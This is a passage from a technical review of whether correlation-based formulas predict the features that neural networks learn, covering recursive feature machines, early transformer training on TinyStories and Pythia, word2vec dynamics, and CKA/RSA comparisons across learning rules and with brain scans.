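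The ansatz also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model. Ziyin and colleagues point out that one can multiply a network's outputs by an invertible matrix and undo this inside the loss. The loss on every example stays the same, but Q changes, so the ansatz usually cannot hold for both versions. Replacing the output gradient with the gradient of the loss removes this dependence.

### The canonical representation hypothesis

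Ziyin and colleagues include this corrected version among six relations that link a layer's activities, errors and weights. The table shows the three matrices they define on each side of a layer.

| Side of the layer | Activities | Errors | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | E[hhᵀ] | E[(Wᵀδ)(Wᵀδ)ᵀ] | WᵀW |
| Output | E[zzᵀ] | E[δδᵀ] | WWᵀ |

The canonical representation hypothesis is that training makes the three matrices in each row proportional to one another. If so, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most are also the ones that affect the loss most, and the layer does not respond to irrelevant variation.

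The argument for the output side extends the balance between learning, decay and noise. Assume again that the squared length of h has the same value, q, for every example. A training step on one example then changes that example's own z by η(qδ − γz). If these changes leave the average of zzᵀ the same and the average weight update is zero, then

E[zzᵀ] = qWWᵀ + (ηq²/2γ) E[δδᵀ]

This links the three matrices, but they are proportional only if the average of WWᵀ also stops changing. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the two stationarity conditions are hard to satisfy together, because they require every update to vanish, not just the average. The main reason they give for the relations failing is that small batches prevent this. They expect the problem to be worse in early layers, where the updates point in many different directions.

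Their experiments fit this pattern. In the last two layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer fully connected network, all six relations held well with strong weight decay. With weak decay, the relations that held best were those between activities and weights on the output side and between errors and weights on the input side. Activities and errors were less aligned in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. Before measuring, the researchers normalised the activities and errors and subtracted their means, because this had given the strongest alignment in pilot experiments.

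When only some of the relations hold, the theory predicts that the matrices become powers of one another. In a transformer with 100 million parameters, the eigenvalues of the activity matrix scaled roughly as the cube of those of the error matrix in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in direct proportion after that. These exponents lie within the predicted range. But the theory allows at least 22 combinations of relations, which can differ between layers of the same network. Without a way to predict which combination a layer will show, this agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

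### Building a learner from the formulas

A stricter test is to build the formula into a learning method that has no layers or backpropagation, and see whether the method finds the same features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with a kernel machine, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. They measured similarity by

k(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / ρ)

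where ρ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each input direction counts. An ordinary kernel machine keeps M fixed. Their recursive feature machine learns it:

1. Start with M equal to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
3. Compute Q for the fitted function, replace M with Q or a power of it, and return to step 2.

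In the earlier example with a label and a stronger noise input, Oja's rule kept the noise. A function that has fitted the labels barely responds to the noise, so Q removes it and keeps the label. The targets therefore affect M through the fitted function.

The theorem gives a second version, which replaces Q with the theorem's own matrix, made symmetric. The next table gives average test accuracies from two studies on the same collection of tabular datasets.

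| Method | Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 121 datasets | Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 120 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel machine with fixed M | 83.76% | 83.71% |
| Recursive feature machine, ansatz | 85.37% | 85.10% |
| Recursive feature machine, theorem | – | 85.22% |
| Neural network | 79.37% | – |

Learning M adds about 1.5 points, so most of the accuracy comes from the kernel. The networks did worse than the fixed kernel, which makes these datasets a poor test of what networks learn. In a more direct comparison, on 12 classification tasks using photographs of faces, the strongest direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the strongest direction in a trained network's first layer.

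The two versions perform almost equally well because their updates are similar. For a common family of kernels, Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that both matrices are sums over the same pairs of training examples. The theorem weights each pair by how similar the two examples are, and the ansatz weights it by how similar both are to the rest of the data.

Two papers also give guarantees for simple cases. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when a target depends on only a few input directions, Q from a kernel fit identifies them. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, study a linear version on noisy data. At every iteration, the learned feature matrix differs from its infinite-data counterpart by at most order √(d/n), where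 n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the target matrix.

### Delayed generalisation on modular addition

Addition modulo 61 wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 3 gives 2. Networks trained on some of the possible pairs often fit those pairs perfectly while failing on the others, and their test accuracy jumps to 100% only much later. This is called delayed generalisation, or grokking.

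Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, reproduced this with recursive feature machines. The kernel machine fits the training pairs exactly at every iteration, so its training loss is always zero. For about eight iterations, its test accuracy stayed near zero and its test loss barely changed, and then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. Throughout this time, M was gradually developing circulant blocks, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The delay can therefore occur without gradient descent or a layered network.

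Networks trained on the same task developed the same kind of blocks in their first-layer feature matrices. The correlation between the feature matrix and the square root of Q was 0.955 for addition and at least 0.924 for subtraction, multiplication and division.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that the version based on the theorem also generalises after a delay and reaches 100% accuracy. But the two versions learned different circulant matrices from the same training pairs. Mallinar and colleagues found that random circulant blocks were enough for an ordinary kernel machine to learn the task. The shared circulant structure explains why all these methods succeed, but success does not show that two methods have learned the same features.

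### Noisy and unbalanced data

The agreement also depends on clean data. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) trained networks and recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic problems with some wrong labels. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the recursive feature machines' accuracy collapsed. With 32% of the labels wrong, the gap was 68 percentage points.

To find out why wrong labels harmed recursive feature machines more than networks, Pasternak trained a kernel machine on the activities of a network's first hidden layer. When the network had learned from data with 16% wrong labels, the kernel machine was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level and beat the network itself. The kernel could therefore cope with wrong labels if it had good features, so the problem was how recursive feature machines learn features. Drawing the training pairs at random with repetition,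 which leaves fewer distinct pairs, also harmed recursive feature machines much more than networks.

Pasternak's modified method first multiplies the labels by the inverse of the kernel matrix, which holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples. This step is meant to let different answers share features. The method also averages M over several iterations and limits how closely the kernel machine fits the data. With wrong labels, it closed an average of 64% of the gap to networks. With pairs drawn at random, it raised accuracy by up to 53 points over the original method. Pasternak tested it only on mathematical tasks and only against fully connected networks.

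Recursive feature machines are still better evidence than a correlation measured after training, because they find useful features without access to a network's weights. They show that the output's sensitivity to the input is enough to learn many of the features that backpropagation finds. But the original version fails the fourth test, which measures the effect of changing the data, and it has to fit the training data before it can compute any features. Early in a transformer's training, when the errors still depend little on the weights, simple statistics of the data may be enough to compute features.

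## Do simple correlations predict what a transformer learns early in training?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. The simplest version has a single layer of weights. Its input has one entry for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. It outputs a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p. With the cross-entropy loss, the error of an output neuron is t − p, where t is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others.

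If the weights start at zero, every token gets the same probability, 1/V. The first gradient step is therefore

ΔW = η E[(t − 1/V)hᵀ]

which is a correlation between the input and the centred target. It has the form of a Hebbian update with the centred target in place of the postsynaptic activity. The ordinary Hebbian update would be zero, because zero weights produce no postsynaptic activity.

Anyone with the text can work out this step by counting. Let P(i) be the share of tokens that are i, and P(j|i) the probability that j comes next after i. The weight from i to j then changes by

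η[P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/V]

With V = 3, P(i) = 0.5 and P(j|i) = 0.8, the factor in brackets is 0.4 − 0.167 = 0.233. If the other two tokens each follow i 10% of the time, their factors are −0.117.

With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.233 to the weight and raises the predicted probability of j from 0.333 to 0.415. This shrinks the error, so the second step adds only 0.192. Training ends when the predicted probability reaches 0.8, however common token i is. A token that is five times rarer but has the same followers gets a first update one fifth the size, yet ends with the same weights. The early correlation therefore gives frequent tokens more influence than they have in the final weights.

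### From one layer to a transformer

A transformer also uses earlier tokens, through attention. At each position, an attention layer averages the vectors from that position and all earlier ones, using its attention weights to set each vector's share. Its value weights transform the average, and the layer adds the result to the vector at that position. After the last layer, the output weights turn each vector into a score for each possible next token.

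*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights, early in training, of a transformer that has only attention layers and whose vectors keep one entry per token throughout. The formulas combine three statistics of the training text. The examples in the table come from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the researchers picked them from each word's 30 strongest associations.

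| Statistic | Large for tokens i and j when | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram matrix, N | j often comes right after i | "red" with "ball", "car" and "balloon" |
| Interchangeability matrix, NᵀN | i and j often come after the same tokens | "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared" |
| Context matrix, Φ | j often appears anywhere before i | "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "water" |

N has a row for each current token and a column for each next token, and its entries are the factors from the single-layer example. Interchangeable words, such as "happy" and "sad", play similar roles but can have different meanings.

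From zero weights, the different parts of the network start learning one after another:

1. At the first step, the attention layers add nothing, so each token's own vector reaches the output weights unchanged. These weights become ηN. Errors cannot yet travel back through output weights of zero, so nothing else changes.
2. At the second step, errors travel back through ηN. The attention weights are still zero, so each position averages evenly over the tokens so far, and this even average is the source of the context matrix. The value weights of every layer become approximately η²ΦᵀNᵀ.
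3. At the third step, the attention weights begin to change. Their gradient passes through both the output weights and the value weights, which makes the change proportional to η⁴.

If both weights in the two-weight chain from the first section started at zero, the hidden value and the hidden error would also be zero, so neither weight would change. The transformer can start learning this way because its input has a direct path around the attention layers.

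After s steps, the leading term is sηN for the output weights and ½s(s − 1)η²ΦᵀNᵀ for the value weights. The term for the attention weights grows roughly as s⁴η⁴/8. It contains the product NᵀNΦ, which scores how well each earlier token predicts what comes after the current one, so the network begins to attend to the more predictive tokens. The weights for the distance between two positions depend on the same scores, grouped by distance.

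### Where the formulas stop being local

The formula for the output weights needs only the current token and the next one. Both are available at the connection if the target counts as a local signal at the output neuron. The value weights need much more. The weight from token a to token b changes in proportion to

Σₖ Φ(k, a) N(b, k)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is large when a tends to appear somewhere before the same tokens that come right after b.

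Suppose "pond" often appears before "fish", and "small" often comes right before "fish". The value weight from "pond" to "small" then grows. When "pond" appears in a later text, the attention layer adds a little of "small" to the current vector, and the output weights turn this into a higher score for "fish".

To make this change, the connection from "pond" to "small" needs the output weights from "small" to every possible next token. This is the weight transport problem again, with Nᵀ in place of the transposed forward weights. The attention weights depend on both the output and the value weights. So although the formulas are simple statistics of the text, a connection could not compute most of them from its own activity.

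Feedback alignment would replace Nᵀ with a fixed random matrix, so its early value weights would be a random recoding of the context statistics. Its first update to the output weights would still be exactly ηN, so a match in the output weights does not show that backpropagation trained the layers below them.

### How long the approximation lasts

The theorem limits how far the real weights can be from the leading terms, but only for a short time. For texts of T tokens and a network of L layers, it covers at most

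(1/η) × min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

steps. With 200 tokens, three layers and a learning rate of 0.005, that is five steps. The theorem also allows random starting weights, but for a vocabulary of 3,000 their standard deviation could be no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

Even within those five steps, the guarantee for the attention weights is weak, because it allows an error hundreds of times larger than the leading term. Attention weights of zero would also satisfy it. The guarantee becomes informative only at much smaller learning rates, so the evidence for the attention formula at practical rates comes from experiments.

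Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model with these settings for 100 passes (3,200 steps) through 65,536 stories, using the 3,000 most common words. They calculated the statistics from the first batch of 2,048 stories and compared the leading terms with the learned weights throughout training. The lowest cosine similarity at any checkpoint was 0.9985 for the output weights, 0.9992 for the value weights and 0.9995 for the attention weights. A vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave similar results over 10 passes.

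With a learning rate ten times higher, all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. Over those 100 passes, the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35. This is equivalent to going from a uniform guess among about 3,000 words to one among about 210, so the network still had much to learn.

The match probably lasts beyond the theorem's five steps because most word pairs are rare. Their entries in N are tiny, so the predictions stay close to uniform for much longer than in the worst case the proof covers. Frequent words have the largest entries and dominate the cosine similarity, so it can be high even if the weights of rare words match poorly.

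These formulas do better on the fourth test than any measurement made after training, because they predict particular weights from the text alone. They also predict how changing the data would affect those weights. If j came after i only 20% of the time in the three-token example, the factor would be −0.067 instead of 0.233, so the weight would fall instead of rising. The formulas for the end of training need the trained network's errors to make a comparable prediction.

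### Removing the predicted part

Im and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the predicted part of its weights. They took the model trained at the higher learning rate, removed the component of one weight matrix along its leading term, and measured the loss again. The intact model's loss was 5.349.

| Weights changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.350 | 5.352 | 5.361 |
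| Value | 6.192 | 6.526 | 6.520 |
| Output (one matrix for the whole model) | – | – | 8.287 |

The theory predicts this order because the output weights grow fastest and the attention weights slowest. Without its bigram component, the output matrix did worse than uniform guessing. The attention formula described the direction of the attention weights well, but the component it described had almost no effect on the loss.

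The large increases are harder to interpret. A cosine similarity of 0.7 means the leading term accounts for about half of a matrix's squared length, so this test removed at least that much from most of the matrices. Removing an equally large component in another direction would show how much of the increases is specific to these statistics.

### Agreement and drift in Pythia

Pythia-1.4B is a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Im and colleagues could not compare its weights with the formulas entry by entry, because it has several attention heads in each layer, fully connected blocks, and token vectors much shorter than its vocabulary. Instead, they fed it one token at a time, recorded each layer's output, and calculated how similar the outputs were for every pair of tokens. They compared this pattern with the one the value formula predicts,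 and made a similar comparison for the attention weights.

Early in training, the agreement was strong in every layer for the outputs and in every layer but the first for attention. It then weakened, starting with the earlier layers, although much of it lasted a relatively long time. Attention heads also began to differ from one another, fastest in the middle of the three layers the researchers examined.

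The statistics came from 100,000 web texts in the OpenWebText collection, while Pythia was trained on a different collection, the Pile. A third collection gave very similar results. So the early associations seem to depend more on broad regularities of written English than on the exact training data.

This is evidence about representations, not weights. Feeding in one token at a time also leaves the attention layers with no earlier tokens to use, so the comparison can show that Pythia relates words to each other in the predicted way, but not that it combines them that way when processing a sentence.

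### One-step learning and associative memories

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba et al., 2022) had already analysed a single training step in a wide network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and random inputs. Each hidden neuron's first update is approximately its outgoing weight times the correlation between input and target. The update to the whole layer is therefore close to a single outer product, which turns the features towards the linear part of the function to be learned. After a small step, the features cannot outperform the best linear model, but after a large enough step they can for some functions. The outgoing weight is the same non-local factor that appears in the transformer's value weights.

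Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed how a matrix can store such correlations without one entry for every pair of tokens. They gave each input token i a fixed random vector uᵢ and each output token j a fixed random vector vⱼ. The matrix

W = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ

then works as an associative memory. Multiplying it by uᵢ and taking the dot product with vⱼ gives approximately αᵢⱼ, because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 1,024 dimensions, the typical dot product between two different vectors of length 1 is only about 0.03.

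Bietti and colleagues proved that gradient descent builds a matrix of this form when the vectors are fixed. Each step changes αᵢⱼ in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted probabilities of j after i, weighted by how often i occurs. When the weights start at zero, the first change is again the bigram correlation. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes later work on how the error rate of these memories depends on model size and the amount of data.

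The same study tracked how a network learns a circuit for predictions that fixed associations between characters cannot make. Its artificial text used the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, except after certain trigger characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same character, but that character changed from sequence to sequence. To predict it, the network has to look back at what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

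Transformers do this with an induction head, which needs two attention layers. The first gives each position information about the token before it. The second finds a position where that previous token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. With the same triggers in every sequence, a two-layer transformer correctly predicted over 99% of these characters after their first appearance, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer. In a simplified version, the network learned the ordinary letter pairs first, then built the induction head starting from the output side and working back towards the input.

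The leading terms of Im and colleagues are the same in every layer, so they cannot explain this division of labour. They describe the associations that a transformer starts from, but an induction head can form only after the layers become different.

### What language models learn first

Language models in ordinary training also begin with simple statistics. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of all four models it examined first approached overall word frequencies and only later reflected context. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text that matched the training data only in the frequencies of single tokens or short sequences. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, summarises the usual order of learning as single-token frequencies, then pairs, then triples.

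This can be consistent with a theory in which pairs come first, because the bigram factor P(j|i) − 1/V is the sum of two parts. The first part, P(j) − 1/V, depends only on how common the next token is, while the second, P(j|i) − P(j), also depends on the current token. In a model whose token vectors overlap, every token pushes the first part in the same direction, so it can grow faster than the second.

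A network's outputs also don't show everything it has learned. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied a checkpoint of Pythia-1B from step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", it gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When the researchers applied the finished model's output weights to the same hidden activity, the correct "are" became more probable. In the Pythia models, the output weights reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By then, a linear classifier could already find information in the hidden activity that the outputs did not yet express.

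Im and colleagues' network starts at zero, so its output weights have to change before any error can reach the layers below. Pythia starts from ordinary random weights, so errors can reach every layer from the first step. Part of the predicted learning order may therefore come from starting at zero. How fast each part learns also matters. When He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output weights, a higher rate made the outputs catch up with the hidden activity sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

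### Formulas for the whole of training

For simpler language models, correlations can predict much more than the first steps. The algorithm word2vec gives each word a vector, called an embedding, and trains words that appear near each other to have large dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small weights, and chose a convenient weighting of the word pairs. Training in very small steps then follows

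dW/dt = ½(M − WWᵀ)W

where each row of W is a word's embedding. Each entry of M compares how often two words appear near each other, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

As in Oja's rule, one term makes the weights grow along the strongest correlations and another stops the growth, but here each direction stops separately. If λ is an eigenvalue of M and s² is the squared size of the embeddings along its eigenvector, then s² grows at the rate s²(λ − s²) until it reaches λ. This takes about ln(λ/s₀²)/λ units of time, where s₀² is the starting value of s². The network therefore learns the directions one after another. With s₀² = 0.0001, it learns a direction with λ = 4 at about time 2.6 and one with λ = 1 at about time 9.2.

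Karkada and colleagues tested the approximation on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting embeddings completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Embeddings calculated directly from M, without training, completed 66.3%. The strongest directions corresponded to topics such as biography, government and geography. The theory uses one set of embeddings where word2vec normally uses two, and they did not test it at the largest scales. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified next-token model that learns vectors for contexts as well as words.

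Some of this structure is still visible in fully trained language models, where the representations of the month names lie roughly on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circle to how often pairs of months appear together, which depends mainly on the time between them. This makes the part of M that covers the months circulant, like the earlier modular addition matrices, so its eigenvectors are waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, which places the months on a circle.

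The circle survived even when the researchers deleted every month-to-month entry from M, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. But pair statistics do not explain everything about the months. "May" is also a verb, and when a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer in a language model. That change depends on how the model uses context, while the basic circle also appears in word embeddings, which have no attention layers.

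## Do networks trained by different rules form the same representations?

Word embeddings and transformers can both arrange the months in a circle, although they differ in architecture and training. The third test is whether different learning rules also lead to the same patterns of activity. Because the same features can end up in different neurons, researchers compare how each network relates a set of inputs to one another.

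### Two measures of similarity

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers show the same images to two networks, calculate the distance between each network's activity patterns for every pair of images, and correlate the two lists of distances. They often use a rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists rank the image pairs in the same order.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. After subtracting each neuron's average activity, researchers take the dot product of the activity patterns for every pair of images and collect the results in a matrix, K for one network and L for the other. In the usual linear version, the score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

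CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Suppose the images are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In layer A, the first neuron has activity 2 for red and −2 for blue, and the second has 1 for circles and −1 for squares. The Euclidean distance is 2 between the two red shapes, 4 between the two circles, and 4.47 between the red circle and the blue square. The table compares layer A with three other layers, using these distances for RSA.

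| Other layer | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A, with the neurons swapped and all activities 10 times larger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour ±6, shape ±1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Colour ±1, shape ±2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Both measures ignore the order of the neurons, rotations of the activity patterns and overall scale. Rank-based RSA also ignores how much larger one distance is than another. Neither measure compares the weights or shows whether later layers use the information.

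If two layers receive the same inputs and have the same feature matrix WᵀW, their CKA before the activation function is exactly 1. This is because CKA compares the dot products between a layer's outputs, and for inputs h and h′ that dot product is hᵀWᵀWh′.

A more flexible approach fits a linear map from one layer to the other before comparing them. A map that doubles the colour activity and halves the shape activity would turn the last layer in the table into layer A, so the two would match perfectly.

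### How the scores can mislead

Standard CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many neurons, as is common with brain recordings. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. With N inputs and P features on each side, it becomes

CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + (N + 1)/P)

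With 100 inputs, two unrelated sets of 10 features score about 0.09, while two unrelated sets of 10,000 features score about 0.99. The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, which hold each pattern's dot product with itself and are large even when the patterns have nothing in common.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers with human brain scans. The standard CKA score barely fell when they paired each brain response with the wrong image. A debiased version, which removes the effect of the diagonal, was close to zero for mismatched and random data and slightly positive for correctly matched scans. They also cite work in which shifting some of the activity patterns changed CKA almost arbitrarily without changing what the network did.

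Flexible measures have a different problem, which is that they can fail to identify the model that generated the data. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this with 20 vision models in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They fitted a linear map to each model to predict 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from one model, refitted all 20, and checked which predicted the artificial judgements best. Even with millions of artificial judgements, the model that had generated them predicted them best less than 80% of the time.

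The errors were systematic, with some models winning too often and others too rarely. Avitan and Golan link them mainly to how the fitted map reshapes each model's distances and how many dimensions the reshaped features use. In an earlier test they describe, CKA identified the correct network when it was among the candidates, but the data contained no noise. A strict measure can therefore give a good model a low score because of a difference in scale, and a flexible measure can score the wrong model above the right one.

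### What each rule does in a very wide network

Theory can predict how representations differ between learning rules. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) studies networks with layers so wide that the randomness of the starting weights averages out. All the rules it compares train the output weights with the true gradient, so they differ only in how they train the hidden layers.

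Let v be the gradient of the network's output with respect to a layer's total inputs z, and let ṽ be the signal that the rule uses in its place. Learning from example j adds rⱼṽⱼhⱼᵀ to the layer's weights, multiplied by the learning rate, where r is the output error. The output for another example i then changes in proportion to

rⱼ (vᵢ · ṽⱼ)(hᵢ · hⱼ)

The first dot product measures how well the rule's signal matches the true gradient, and the second measures how similar the two examples are in that layer. Summing the products of these two over all layers gives the effective kernel K, which determines how the predictions change:

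dfᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ

The two-weight chain from the first section has one example, so K is a single number. The output weight contributes 0.5² = 0.25 under every rule. The first weight contributes 2 × 2 = 4 under gradient descent and 2 × 1 = 2 under feedback alignment with a feedback weight of 1. If the feedback weight is −1, the first weight contributes −2, so K is negative and the update moves the output away from the target of 2.

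Bordelon and Pehlevan also study an error-modulated Hebbian rule, in which ṽ is the output error times the postsynaptic activity. Since the update already contains the error once, the full rule is

ΔW = η r² f(z)hᵀ

In the chain, this rule makes the first weight contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1.

#### When the features stay fixed

In the theory's lazy limit, many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output, but the hidden activities stay almost the same, so the kernel keeps its starting value. Every layer contributes to this kernel under gradient descent, but only the output layer does under direct feedback alignment, error-modulated Hebbian learning, and feedback alignment with unrelated random weights. These three rules therefore learn no more than a network that trains only its output weights on top of random features.

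This is because v depends on random outgoing weights, which start out unrelated to both the feedback weights and the neuron's own activity. In a very wide layer, v · ṽ therefore averages to zero, and it stays at zero because the features cannot change. If the feedback weights have a correlation ρ with the starting forward weights, each layer's contribution is multiplied by ρ for every step down from the output. With ρ = 0.5 and three hidden layers, the weights below the output layer contribute, from top to bottom, a half, a quarter and an eighth of what they would under gradient descent.

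#### When the features change

If the hidden activities can change, v and ṽ align under feedback alignment, and the lower layers begin to contribute. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equations exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs. The result depends on the product γ₀y, where y is the target's size and γ₀ sets how much the features change. The table shows how strongly the hidden activity varies with the target after training, as a squared size that starts at 1.

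| Rule | γ₀y = 2 | γ₀y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.24 | 10.05 |
| Feedback alignment, unrelated feedback weights | 2.39 | 7.10 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback copied from the starting weights | 1.72 | 5.97 |

All three networks fit their targets perfectly, so accuracy cannot explain why their hidden layers differ. Feedback alignment with unrelated weights changes the features slightly more than gradient descent in the first case and much less in the second. Copying the starting weights reduces the change because the hidden layer's first updates move the output in the right direction, so the error disappears before the features change much.

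The error-modulated Hebbian rule behaves differently because squaring the error removes its sign. For a given example, an output that is too low by 1 produces the same hidden update as an output that is too high by 1. In the exact solution, each example's hidden activity grows at a rate that depends on the size of its error, but examples with the same target do not become more similar. The output weights use the signed error, so most of the task learning happens there.

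The theory matched simulations of networks with a few thousand neurons per layer, including some with ReLU or tanh activations. However, Bordelon and Pehlevan implemented it only for fully connected networks, and solving the equations is too slow for large datasets. They also cite a 2020 analysis of linear networks by Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, which covered gradient descent, contrastive Hebbian learning and predictive coding. It found that how networks represent hierarchies depends strongly on the learning rule.

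### Spiking networks with more and less local rules

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality*, measured the differences directly. They trained networks of spiking neurons with two hidden layers, of 120 and 84 neurons, on a version of MNIST that records changes in pixels over time. The three rules differ in how local they are:

- Backpropagation through time stores the network's activity at every moment and sends errors back through the whole record.
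- E-prop replaces the stored record with eligibility traces and sends the output error directly to each layer.
- DECOLLE gives each layer its own loss, which depends on a fixed random readout of that layer.

CKA was high between backpropagation and e-prop in the first two layers, with a similar pattern between e-prop and DECOLLE, but CKA was low between backpropagation and DECOLLE. This is possible because CKA is a cosine similarity, so two networks can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If two of the similarities are 0.8, the third can be as low as 0.28.

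Only one of these pairs had nearly equal accuracy. In the version without recurrent connections, backpropagation reached 97.1%, e-prop 96.8% and DECOLLE 93.6%. The low similarity between backpropagation and DECOLLE could therefore reflect their difference in accuracy as well as their difference in locality. Separating the rule's effect from ordinary variation would also require measuring the similarity between networks trained by the same rule from different starting weights.

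Despite their high CKA, the networks trained by backpropagation and e-prop also differed in how well they withstood adversarial attack. When Lin and colleagues altered the inputs slightly to mislead the networks, accuracy fell to 16.8% for backpropagation and 41.3% for e-prop at the same strength of attack. The attack used gradients, which may have made the backpropagation-trained network an easier target.

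The researchers also trained an ordinary network by conventional methods and converted it into a spiking one. Its representations had low similarity to those of every spiking network they had trained directly, including the one trained by backpropagation through time. So the type of neuron and the conversion can matter as much as the learning rule.

### Comparisons with the human visual system

Some researchers use brain recordings as a common reference. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared networks trained by four rules with functional MRI scans, which measure blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. This small, single-author study used scans of three people looking at 720 photographs of objects. The networks had three convolutional and two fully connected layers and trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10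 images, with five random seeds per rule.

The next table lists the RSA scores for V1, the primary visual cortex, and for LOC, a later visual area that responds to objects. The spike-timing rule is a version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, described in the first section. The test accuracies come from one seed.

| Training | Test accuracy | V1 | LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
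| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Spike-timing rule | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

All the scores are low, partly because the scans are noisy. The average correlation between the distances from one person's scans and those from the other two people combined was only 0.051 at V1 and 0.018 at LOC. Average image brightness alone scored 0.054 at V1, slightly more than the best network.

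#### The untrained network's lead at V1

The headline result, that the untrained network beat backpropagation at V1, did not hold up in Leutenegger's later checks. The first, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), presented the photographs at 32 pixels, the width of the images the networks had trained on, instead of 224. The untrained network's lead then disappeared.

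Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (November 2026) traced the lead to how the original analysis processed the scans. RSA often defines distance as 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, and a response that all images share can distort this measure. Suppose two images produce the patterns (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) in three voxels. Their correlation is −1. If every image also adds (5, 5, −10), the patterns become (6, 4, −10) and (4, 6, −10), and their correlation rises to 0.97, although the difference between the two patterns is unchanged.

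If this shared response is not removed, the distances depend mostly on how strongly each image evokes it. The untrained network's distances also depended heavily on overall response strength, more than the trained network's did, and this raised its score. The untrained network was not clearly better than the trained one at predicting which images evoked strong responses. Removing the shared response reduced its lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

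Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the shared response in would create the same lead in a second dataset, with scans of eight people. The lead appeared in all eight, but backpropagation was ahead in all eight with that dataset's standard processing. Backpropagation was also ahead in both datasets when a regression predicted each voxel's response from the network's features. Part of the original result is still unexplained, because the untrained network kept a small lead in the first dataset when the analysis used ordinary distances instead of correlations.

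In the original RSA, the spike-timing rule scored slightly higher than backpropagation at V1, but with the same regression, backpropagation scored higher than all the other trained rules. A simple description of each image's brightness and contrast still predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

#### Object-selective cortex

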